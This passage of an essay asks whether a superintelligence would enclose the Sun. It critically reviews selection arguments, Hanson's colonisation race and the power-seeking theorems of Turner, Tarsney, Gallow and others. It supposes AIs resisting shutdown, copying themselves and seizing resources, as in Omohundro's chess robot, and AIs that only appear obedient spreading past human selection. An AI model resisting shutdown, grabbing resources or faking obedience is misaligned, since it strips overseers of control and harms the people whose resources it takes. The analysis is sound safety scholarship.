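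The pi machine, for example, would turn a planet into processors that only calculate pi, which an empowerment maximiser would consider a terrible waste. The empowerment maximiser might still enclose the Sun, since any light that escaped would reduce its options, but it would want to store as much of the energy as it could. If all superintelligences maximised empowerment, they might well capture everything within reach without hurrying to use it up, but there's no good reason to think they would all maximise empowerment.

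### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross told io9, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures. This reverses the order of the usual story, in which somebody builds a very intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world.

The physics behind this is in Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They imagine all the paths that a system could follow from its present state over the next *τ* seconds, and measure how varied those paths are with a quantity called the causal path entropy, *S*c. Then they push the system in whichever direction increases it fastest:

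*F* = *T*c ∇*S*c(*X*, *τ*)

*X* is the present state, ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, and *T*c sets the strength of the force. This force moves the system towards conditions from which more can happen later, whereas an ordinary entropic force, such as the one that makes a stretched rubber band contract, moves it towards conditions that it can realise in more ways now.

They tried the force in four simulations. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In the second, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it. In the third, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled in unison on the ends of a string and brought an object within reach. The last two imitate tests of tool use and cooperation that researchers give to chimpanzees,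 rooks and elephants, and nobody had programmed the solutions.

The results are striking, but the researchers built the force into the simulations. Ball (2013) noted that they "just imposed that property" on the particles. There is no reason for particles to behave that way, although evolution might favour creatures that do something similar. The simulations suggest that a system that seeks open futures will sometimes look intelligent, but they don't show that every intelligent system seeks them. The machine that answers questions and then stops is a counterexample.

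Wissner-Gross and Freer say the force vanishes if the system is fully deterministic, doesn't look ahead at all, or has the same dynamics everywhere. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that it vanishes far more often. If time advances in steps and the random noise is equally strong everywhere, the paths from every starting point are equally varied, so there is no direction to push in. He added that the description is incomplete in continuous time, because the entropy depends on a quantity that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. He allowed that walls that absorb particles could still make a difference.

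In the interview, Wissner-Gross supported his view with Go programs, whose best move is the one that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. But such a program will close off billions of possible games if that raises the share of winning ones among those that remain, and at the end of a game it has no options left. A player who tried only to keep the board open would play badly. The example fits an agent that values options as a means to its goal, as the pi machine values electricity.

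The particle also behaves differently from what the Dyson-sphere argument predicts. It moves to the spot with the most room around it and stays there instead of filling the box.

Steven Dick, formerly NASA's chief historian, proposed an *Intelligence Principle*. As Curtis and colleagues describe it, the main force in a culture's development is the accumulation and spread of knowledge, which Dick expects to lead eventually to a universe populated mostly by machines. The principle concerns long-lived cultures, so a single machine could be an exception. It also concerns knowledge, and it's unclear how much energy knowledge requires. A civilisation that wanted to understand everything might build enormous computers, or it might find after a million years that it had learned most of what there was to learn. If the principle holds at all, it's probably because selection favours cultures that keep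 improving over those that stop.

### What selection favours

In biology, an organism's fitness is how many surviving descendants it leaves compared with others in its population. Natural selection occurs only when individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit and that affect how many offspring they have. A machine that never copies itself has no descendants for selection to act on, however much energy it uses.

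When those conditions hold, the result can occur without anyone wanting it. Suppose two lineages of machines start out equal in number, and the ratio of one to the other grows by 1% a year. After a century, the faster-growing lineage outnumbers the other by 2.7 to 1, and after 1,000 years by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). In *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses the same reasoning to argue that space colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

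The slower lineage can be outnumbered without going extinct, however. If it has a million members and maintains that number, it will still exist after 1,000 years, alongside 21 billion members of the faster lineage. It disappears only if the faster lineage takes something it needs.

In 1922 the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more of the available energy and use it to survive and reproduce. According to his *maximum power principle*, the total flow of energy through the living world rises as these organisms spread, provided that some matter and energy are still unused. The Sun easily meets this condition, since nearly all of its light misses Earth. A lineage of machines that could run on that light would have an enormous resource to itself.

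*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) extends this reasoning to non-living matter. The experimenters put silver particles in two vials of alcohol and applied a high voltage to both at once. The particles can link up into a bridge that conducts electricity, but usually only one vial formed a good bridge. Once it had, the voltage across the other vial dropped, leaving the particles there without enough energy to build their own. The experimenters propose that the same process could drive civilisations up the Kardashev scale, which is a very large extrapolation from two vials. They acknowledge that physicists do not generally accept the broader idea that systems maximise their production of entropy.

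The main problem with using Lotka's principle here is that selection favours machines that make more copies of themselves, and energy helps only as far as it leads to more copies. By this measure, a machine that spends a star's output on calculating digits of pi wastes nearly all of it. A machine that copies itself twice as fast on a thousandth of the power would soon outnumber it. Ten doublings would turn one such machine into about a thousand, which together would use the star's whole output, so in the long run selection does seem to favour filling whatever space is available. But the machines that filled it would be whichever kind copied best, and they might have little in common with the lone maximiser that most versions of the argument describe.

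### Selection among AIs on Earth

Selection could begin well before anybody reaches space. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that AI already meets the conditions for natural selection. Companies develop many different systems. New systems inherit features from old ones because developers copy, retrain and imitate what worked. The systems that do best in the market or in war are copied more and have more successors. Hendrycks expected competition to push people into handing more and more decisions to AIs, and he expected selfish AIs, which further their own spread at the expense of others, to do well as this happened.

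So far, though, people do most of the selecting. After thousands of years of intense selection by breeders, most dogs are friendlier to humans than wolves are. Customers likewise favor AI systems that are useful, cheap and reasonably obedient. People will probably make more copies of a system that does the same work on half the electricity, which favors machines that each use less electricity even while total consumption goes up.

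Hendrycks's case is stronger for a later period, when AIs decide which AIs to build and run. An AI's success would then depend much less on whether people like it. Even before that, customers can select only for behaviour they can see, so a system that only seems obedient spreads as well as one that is obedient. This is a serious reason to worry about who ends up in control. The argument is less specific about what would happen to the Sun, because it doesn't settle whether the most successful AIs would seek as much energy as possible or would just be numerous.

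### Hanson's race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives the most detailed selection argument about space. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change them, that each colony can act independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unoccupied stars, so whoever reaches a star first gets it. A colony settles at a star, builds up resources, then launches "seeds" towards other stars. Eventually, the colonists at the leading edge will be the descendants of whoever moved fastest, whatever the original settlers wanted.

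The central condition is simple. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. Each colony then has

*G* = *N* / *A*

successful offspring. At the leading edge, Hanson shows, *G* must be 1. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten of them get through. Some other colony could send its seeds out earlier or faster, lose more of them, and still have one or two descendants ahead of everybody else. Those descendants become the new leading edge, and they face the same pressure. This goes on until 999 of every 1,000 seeds die on the way. The colonists burn up the resources of each star in a race that leaves them, on average, no more numerous than before.

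This argument resembles the Dyson-sphere argument but makes a different prediction, because the fastest colonists win and a complete swarm takes time to build. Hanson expects regions the wave has passed through to contain "large amounts of unused resources" and very few colonists. Any stragglers would be hurrying to catch up, so they wouldn't take on the slow extraction projects that might produce large visible structures. Selection therefore favours taking what is quick to extract at each star and moving on. In some cases, however, he could show that colonists do best to stay until local growth slows, which might leave time for a great deal of building around the first star.

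*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers longer jumps. Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations to work on. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 hops. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, there may be only a few generations, and selection has far less opportunity to change the colonists' values.

But competition can favour big energy projects even without selection over many generations. When two groups race for the same distant targets and each can see what the other is doing, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins outright, because it can match every probe its rival sends and make its own slightly faster. It also helps to take over nearby resources first and use them to launch the long-distance probes. Over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's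 delay, so a group that expects a race has a good reason to capture its own star's energy before it sets off. This is a better argument for a Dyson sphere than any drawn from the definitions of intelligence, but it applies only to agents that want distant galaxies and have rivals who want them too.

### When selection stops

All of this depends on competition continuing. In a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2003) insisted that evolution always wins in the end, but he made an exception for "a unified control over the universe". Nobody can outbreed such a singleton, so its behavior depends on its goals, and it can leave the Sun alone for a billion years without any loss of fitness.

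The selection argument depends on competition among many agents, so it is hard to combine with Bostrom's strongest claims about acquiring resources, which concern a singleton. Someone who predicts that a single superintelligence will take over the world can't also use natural selection to explain why it will then want the Sun's energy, except perhaps by arguing that selection shaped its goals before it took over.

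Agreements can do the same job if someone enforces them. Economists have a standard model of a wasteful race, which goes back to Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's expected share equals its share of the total effort. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first expects

*V* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

When both sides spend *V*/4, neither can gain by changing its effort. Together they use up half the prize's value, which leaves each with *V*/4. Splitting the prize peacefully would have given each *V*/2. Superintelligences could presumably work this out, and they would have a strong incentive to find a deal and ensure that it holds.

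Whether they could enforce it depends partly on distance. Hanson thinks it would be especially hard to enforce property rights against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Enforcement should be much easier inside the solar system, since light from the Sun reaches Earth in about eight minutes and no one could hide a half-built swarm. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate well before anyone leaves, the race may never start.

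Selection also slows down when copies are faithful. Animals pass on mutations with every generation, but a machine can store several copies of its goals and compare them. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of an error in a particular bit, and goes by the majority. The chance of a wrong result is about three in a billion billion. With more copies the risk soon becomes negligible, and a lineage could in principle keep the same goals for billions of years. This prevents new variation, but selection can still act on variation that was there at the start, such as among a thousand AIs that set out with different goals. A machine might also change its descendants' goals on purpose, if it thought that would help them win.

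Even where competition continues, it may not favour agents that value expansion for its own sake. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations: the Locusts, who want only to spread, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Locusts spend nothing on happiness, but the Eudaimonians can expand just as fast if they wait to start on the happy lives until they have reached the last galaxy within range.

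The Eudaimonians lose very little by remembering their real purpose. A probe that can rebuild an industrial civilisation already carries a huge amount of information, and instructions for what to do at the end add almost nothing to it. Shulman suggested that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After a journey of 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Even this delay would eventually matter in an endless universe, but in ours cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition ends before the delay can add up to much.

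If Shulman is right, we can infer little from selection about what the winners would eventually do with their resources. His argument is less reassuring about what they would do before then, because a patient Eudaimonian and a Locust behave the same way until the race is over. But expansion need not use up a whole star. In earlier work that Sandberg describes, a civilisation sends replicating probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. A civilisation with no rival to outrun might need no more than that.

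## Why resources are useful for almost any goal, and what has been proved

According to the instrumental convergence argument, a lone superintelligence would have a reason to want the Sun's energy because energy would help it achieve whatever goals it already has. Neither intelligence nor natural selection gives it such a reason. Omohundro and Bostrom made the argument informally, and several researchers have since tried to prove it. Their theorems hold, but how far they apply to the Sun depends on each theorem's assumptions about goals and choices.

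### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot that only wants to play chess. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it couldn't play chess while unplugged. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

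He argues briefly that space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work) help with almost any goal, and that a machine whose only goal is to play chess has no particular reason to avoid hurting anyone to get them.

This assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources, as it does for the agent that keeps paying to swap apples and pears. Competition pushes people to fix only the mistakes that competitors can currently exploit, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all such mistakes in advance and remove them, if the repairs didn't take too many resources. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

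### When resources are worth having

Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on what their owner can make out of them. With mature technology, a superintelligence could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backup systems, defences or whole simulated civilisations, and any of these could take more than one planet's worth. He therefore rejects the view that a superintelligence would probably settle for enough computing power to run its mind, and perhaps a pleasant virtual reality, because it has no peers to impress. That view assumes a superintelligence would lack the main reason for wanting more, since people usually want far more than they need to stay alive, often for the sake of status.

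Extra resources would also take very little effort to acquire. A machine would need to launch only one working *von Neumann probe*, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds at its destination, and the copies could continue the expansion. So Bostrom thinks expansion could be worthwhile even for a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet, since it could use distant matter to compute better ways of running the planet and to defend it. He expects a singleton with almost any final goal to send probes in all directions. They would fill a sphere that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until cosmic expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

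Impatience would not necessarily stop this. To an agent that discounts the future, the resources gained from a probe launched in 100 million years are worth almost nothing today, but the same discount applies to the resources used to launch it, so the agent would compare the two as it would for a launch now. Discounting affects the decision through the wait between using resources and gaining more. If the agent requires an extra 1% for each year it waits, compounded annually, a project that yields nothing for 1,000 years must then yield about 21,000 times the resources put into it. That would rule out many journeys to other stars, but solar collectors near the Sun could start to return the resources used to build them much sooner.

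Bostrom adds several conditions. An agent that lacks easy ways of getting resources, or of turning them into something useful, may find the effort not worth it. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything nearby. An agent that doesn't know whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic questions that Bostrom says nobody fully understands, and it might even suspect that it is living in a simulation run by one of them. He also says a singleton might decline to develop a technology because it would take too much effort, break an earlier promise, risk a rebellion or violate its final goal. The same reasons could stop it from building a Dyson swarm.

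### Minsky's theorem-proving machine

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested an early example of a harmless goal leading a machine to use enormous resources. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a larger version, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware.

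The hypothesis is no longer open. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, noted how much symbolic meaning Bostrom's scenario had given the problem.

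Minsky's problem has since been solved without a planet's worth of resources, and a machine with that goal could now look up the answer. His example therefore illustrates only a task where more computing always seems worth having because nobody knows how much will be enough. The pi machine is a better example because pi has no last digit.

### Two regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives one of the earliest mathematical versions of the argument. It divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the state of each region and wants the highest possible total at the end. It can act in every region, and some actions yield resources that it can use elsewhere. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

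Their simplest case is a universe made of 0s and 1s. An agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and turns the bit into a permanent X. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may care more about 1s in some regions than in others.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. Region A starts as 0000, and the agent gets one point for every 1 there. Region B starts as 0101, and the people who live there like it that way. The agent is indifferent to B.

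If the agent stays out of B, it has to get its energy from A. The best it can do is burn two of A's bits and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in B, it can turn every bit in A into a 1 and score 4. So it burns B, even though it isn't hostile to the people who live there.

The people might not be safe even if the agent cared about their region too. The table shows the best plan when a 1 in B is worth something.

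| Points for each 1 in B | Region A at the end | Region B at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.7 | 111X | X1X1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1XXX | 1111 | 9 |

In the last row, the agent cares about B twice as much as about A and burns most of A to improve B. The people still lose their pattern, because they wanted 0101 and the agent wanted 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general result using a *cheap lunch*, a plan that returns all the resources it uses, plus some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than went into making them. If an agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with its best plan, then adding it gives a plan that is just as good. If the extra resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best plan takes something from the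 region. This remains true for an agent that cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's condition could matter to the agent.

The pi machine meets these conditions. Its goal doesn't depend on what happens to the space around the Sun, collectors produce more energy than it takes to build them, and more energy means more digits. It is easy to overlook the condition that the energy must make a better result possible elsewhere. If region A had started as 1111, the agent would have had no use for the energy in B, and the theorem would imply only that taking it was no worse for the agent's goal than leaving it.

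The model also implies that an agent with access to a rich region still gains by stripping a poor one, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. This counters the objection that a superintelligence would leave people alone because space has so much energy. Likewise, the agent will trade with a region's inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than taking everything would.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible but unsurprising, just as it is unsurprising that he grinds coffee beans every morning when he cares little about their welfare. He argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain why a superintelligence would care so little about people. Designers presumably choose the weights, so they could give the human region a large one, and the agent would then move resources into it. The best reply is in the last row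 of the table, where a large weight on the wrong feature of B still ruins B. But the theorems don't address whether designers would make that mistake, which depends on how people build AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and that real systems would have to rely on approximations.

### Counting reward functions

The two-region agent has a goal that more energy always serves, until it runs out of bits to change. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to say something about *most* goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward *R* from each state it visits. It multiplies rewards by a factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the total it collects from state *s* if it always makes the best choice. The *power* of a state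 is

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A machine that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. A machine in a hallway that must choose one of three rooms and stay there will pick the best. The best of three such numbers averages 3/4, so that is the machine's power. With nine rooms, its power is 9/10. Empowerment is based on the number of rooms, while this measure also reflects how much the agent could gain from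 choosing among them.

These figures depend on how likely each reward is, which nobody knows for a future AI. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by shuffling rewards. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or enter one of the three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. It gets 3 for being off, and 0, 1 and 2 for the rooms, so it switches itself off. If we swap the 3 with the reward for any room, it goes to that room instead. We can assign the four rewards in 24 ways. Six put the 3 on being off and 18 put it on a room, so the machine avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the cases. The proportion is the same for any four different rewards.

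The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the agent's world. If the possibilities after the first action include a relabelled copy of those after the second, then at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, keeping options open is best under most reward functions, and so, usually, is avoiding shutdown.

The theorem doesn't mention energy, matter or other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would usually gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. The theorem applies only if a machine that takes the resources has a copy of every possibility it would otherwise have had. In practice, it might lose some, such as the possibility of a peaceful century if it starts a war over sunlight. The theorem also describes the best policy for a given reward function,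 and a trained system may follow a different one.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney wanted a more general result that didn't rely on rewards for each step. He defines the power of a position as the range of *lotteries* it offers, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. A *random agent* is an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities are drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution favours no outcome over any other, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that likes all outcomes equally.

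He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence, which apply to four kinds of power. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

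| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Highest grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Room for improvement in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, once we swap the names of some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, once we swap the names of some outcomes | Strict |

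One set of options can include another, as a menu of tea or coffee includes a menu of tea alone. A coffee drinker always picks the longer menu, while a tea drinker doesn't care and tosses a coin. If half of all agents prefer each drink, a random agent picks the longer menu three times out of four.

Interiority is much more demanding. Suppose that in the weaker position three outcomes each have a one-third chance, whatever the agent does. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one of them to one-half, leaving the other two at one-quarter each. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes does better in the stronger position, so it would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of power. He admits that this is an idealisation, since it assumes these resources help with *any*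 goal the agent could have.

The permuted kinds apply to more choices, because the two positions can offer different outcomes, but the predictions are weaker. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of winning a boat and a 1/3 chance of winning a car. Another path lets the agent choose either a 1/3 chance of the boat and a 1/2 chance of the car, or a 1/6 chance of the boat and a 2/3 chance of the car. In every case, the remaining 1/6 is the chance of a third prize. The second path is more powerful in the sense of permuted inclusion, but anyone who prefers the boat to the car will take the first, and a random agent is equally likely to take either.

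### Why no ranking covers every choice

Real choices usually involve giving something up, so it may be that none of the four kinds of power applies. Tarsney proves that no other definition could cover every such case. For example, an agent might have one of two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The power to *remove* lets it eliminate one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The power to *boost* lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

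An agent that is easy to please gives a utility of 1 to nine of the ten outcomes and 0 to the other. If it can remove one outcome, it removes the bad one and is certain of a good one. If it can boost one outcome instead, its expected utility is only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is 1/9 from removing and 1/4 from boosting, so it prefers to boost.

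A random agent's choice therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please. Tarsney's definition allows for nearly all agents being easy to please or nearly all being hard to please, so any ranking of the two powers would give the wrong prediction in one of these cases. To predict whether a machine would choose a small, safe computer or a risky plan to enclose the Sun, we would need to know more about what the machine wants.

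An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected-utility maximiser's goals are, no other position gives it higher expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries over outcomes changes expected utility only slightly. A superintelligence with a good chance of getting such power would therefore usually be tempted to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. In a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for nearly absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

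This fits Bostrom's focus on a singleton, but it doesn't lead directly to a Dyson sphere. A machine that could enclose the Sun at any time would already have a great deal of power without building anything. And one person's power over an outcome reduces another's only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order.

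### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we can conclude about a superintelligence if we know nothing about its desires. His model randomly assigns how much the machine values each possible world, independently of the others. A world includes what the machine did as well as the result, so the model allows that a machine that likes calculating pi might also dislike interrupting its calculations to rearrange the planet.

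Under these assumptions, a machine making a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If its only options are to capture the Sun's energy or not, the odds are even. With more options, the odds can differ, but an option's odds don't become negligible just because it sounds strange. With *n* options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which means at least 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

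Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one world can have a very high or very low value, whereas an act that could lead to many worlds has a value closer to the average. The act with the highest value is therefore more likely to be one with a certain outcome. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

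The machine is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either change its desires, after which it would certainly choose prize *a*, or keep them and choose freely between *a* and *b*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires. If each result is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

The last is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day the machine can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The machine's favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so there is a nine in ten chance that it will wait on the first day.

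Having more choices later is different from surviving or gaining wealth. Gallow imagines a game in which the machine can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards later choices makes the machine more likely to play, although playing could destroy it. A machine that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to acquire resources first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or staying alive.

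A bias can make an outcome more likely and still leave it unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The best reply is that real goals are much less random than this. If Gallow's machine highly values a world with a billion digits of pi, we can't infer anything about how it values a world with two billion. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi prefers the second world for the same reason it values the first, and most goals that people would give a machine also treat similar results similarly. When they do, energy can be systematically useful. Gallow could answer that this assumes something about the machine's goals, and that such assumptions need evidence from actual AI systems. That seems right, but finding evidence that goals have some structure is easier than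 finding out exactly what they are.

Tarsney argues that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power is more than enough reason to worry. For the Sun, it matters whether we ask if every superintelligence would want to capture its energy or if at least one would. If ten superintelligences each had an independent 50% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one would is 1,023 in 1,024.

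### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that the theorems show that agents will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. His main target is the shuffling argument of Turner and colleagues, which favours whichever part of the world contains more states. He replaces the one state of being off with *Dreamland*, a large number of states in which a machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland.

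Suppose we replace the single "off" state in the earlier example with nine states of Dreamland. The machine could now end up in any of 12 states, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the shuffles of the rewards. By the same reasoning that led us to expect most machines to avoid shutdown, three-quarters of them should now choose to stay in Dreamland for ever.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a problem whichever way they respond. If they accept the prediction, offering every AI a big enough Dreamland would easily fix the danger. If they say that an intelligent machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they admit that the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, so it no longer matters much that being off is only one state.

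He adds that we can't learn what a particular agent could easily have wanted by shuffling its rewards. Thorstad would assign a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The same might be true of a superintelligence that had learned from a reasonable education.

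Defenders can stop counting states and instead specify which differences between states matter to a goal. For a machine whose goal is to calculate pi, cure diseases or build houses, the outside world matters and every state of Dreamland is equally useless, so it would stay out however many states we added. This seems to me the natural reading of the original argument, but it replaces a theorem about most reward functions with a claim about which goals training will produce. Dreamland is less of a problem for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, which depends on whether extra resources would improve the final score, not on the number of states.

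Thorstad notes that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but his other values stop him. That money belongs to someone, whereas nearly all sunlight misses Earth and nobody uses it. A superintelligence with Thorstad's scruples would refuse to disempower people, but it might see nothing wrong with collecting the unused light. His example is therefore a stronger objection to the prediction that a superintelligence would take what people depend on than to the prediction that it would capture the Sun's energy.

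### More rather than less

These results most strongly support the first of the four claims about resources, that they are *useful*. Energy helps an agent whenever it lets the agent get something it wants and could not otherwise get, which is true for a very wide range of goals.

They support the second claim, that agents *pursue* resources, only under further conditions. The agent has to act roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, the resources have to be worth more to it than what it gives up to get them, and none of its other goals can prevent it from acquiring them. Easily built solar collectors in empty space could readily meet these conditions for many goals.

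They don't settle the third claim, that agents *maximise* resources. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney compare positions with more and fewer possibilities, but an agent that prefers the position with more possibilities might not want still more once it got there. The agent in the universe of 0s and 1s uses up nearly everything, but only because Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave it a goal that every extra 1 advances.

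None of them supports the fourth claim, that agents *use resources up quickly*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is scored only on the final state, so it could leave region B alone until just before the end and get the same score.

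## Whether an agent ever has enough

A machine that prefers more energy to less will still leave most of the Sun's energy uncollected if the extra energy is worth less to it than the trouble of collecting it. So step 3 of the argument depends on how quickly additional energy loses its value. An agent with a satiable goal needs only a limited amount, while one with an insatiable goal can always gain something substantial from more.

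### The other half of the Sun

Suppose three expected-utility maximisers each control some amount of power, *x*, measured in gigawatts (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). The pi machine has a utility of *x*, assuming for simplicity that the number of digits it computes is proportional to its power. A logarithmic machine has a utility of ln *x*, so each doubling of power is worth the same to it. Economists often model people's attitude to money this way. A city machine, whose only goal is to run one city well, has a utility of *x* / (*x* + *k*), with *k* = 1 gigawatt. One gigawatt gets it halfway to the best possible result, and 99 gigawatts get it 99% of the way.

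Suppose each machine already has half of the Sun's output and could try for the other half.

| | Pi machine | Logarithmic machine | City machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with 1 gigawatt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility with half the Sun's output | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 39.8 | 1 − 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Utility with all of it | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 40.5 | 1 − 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Gain from the other half | utility doubles | 0.69 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
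| Largest acceptable risk of ending up with 1 gigawatt | 50% | 1.7% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The city machine's gain is almost exactly *k* / *L*, where *L* is the Sun's output.

We could multiply all the city machine's utilities by 10¹⁸ without changing any of its decisions, so its gain is small only relative to what else it could gain or lose. The last row of the table shows this comparison for an attempt that could fail and leave the machine with a single gigawatt. The pi machine would accept nearly even odds of failure. The city machine would refuse if the chance of failure were above one in 190 million billion, and no real project is that safe.

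The city machine would take the rest of the sunlight if it could have it without effort or risk. It therefore meets Yudkowsky's condition for a Dyson sphere, that the machine can always do a little better with one more erg. But this leads to a Dyson sphere only if the extra erg takes little or nothing to get. Grace illustrates this with her own love life. Control of the universe would help her find romance, and she would accept it as a gift, but getting it would take so much effort and so many resources that seeking it to get a date would be laughable. She accepts that a superintelligence would find it easier, and asks whether it would be so much easier that taking over becomes the best move for nearly every goal.

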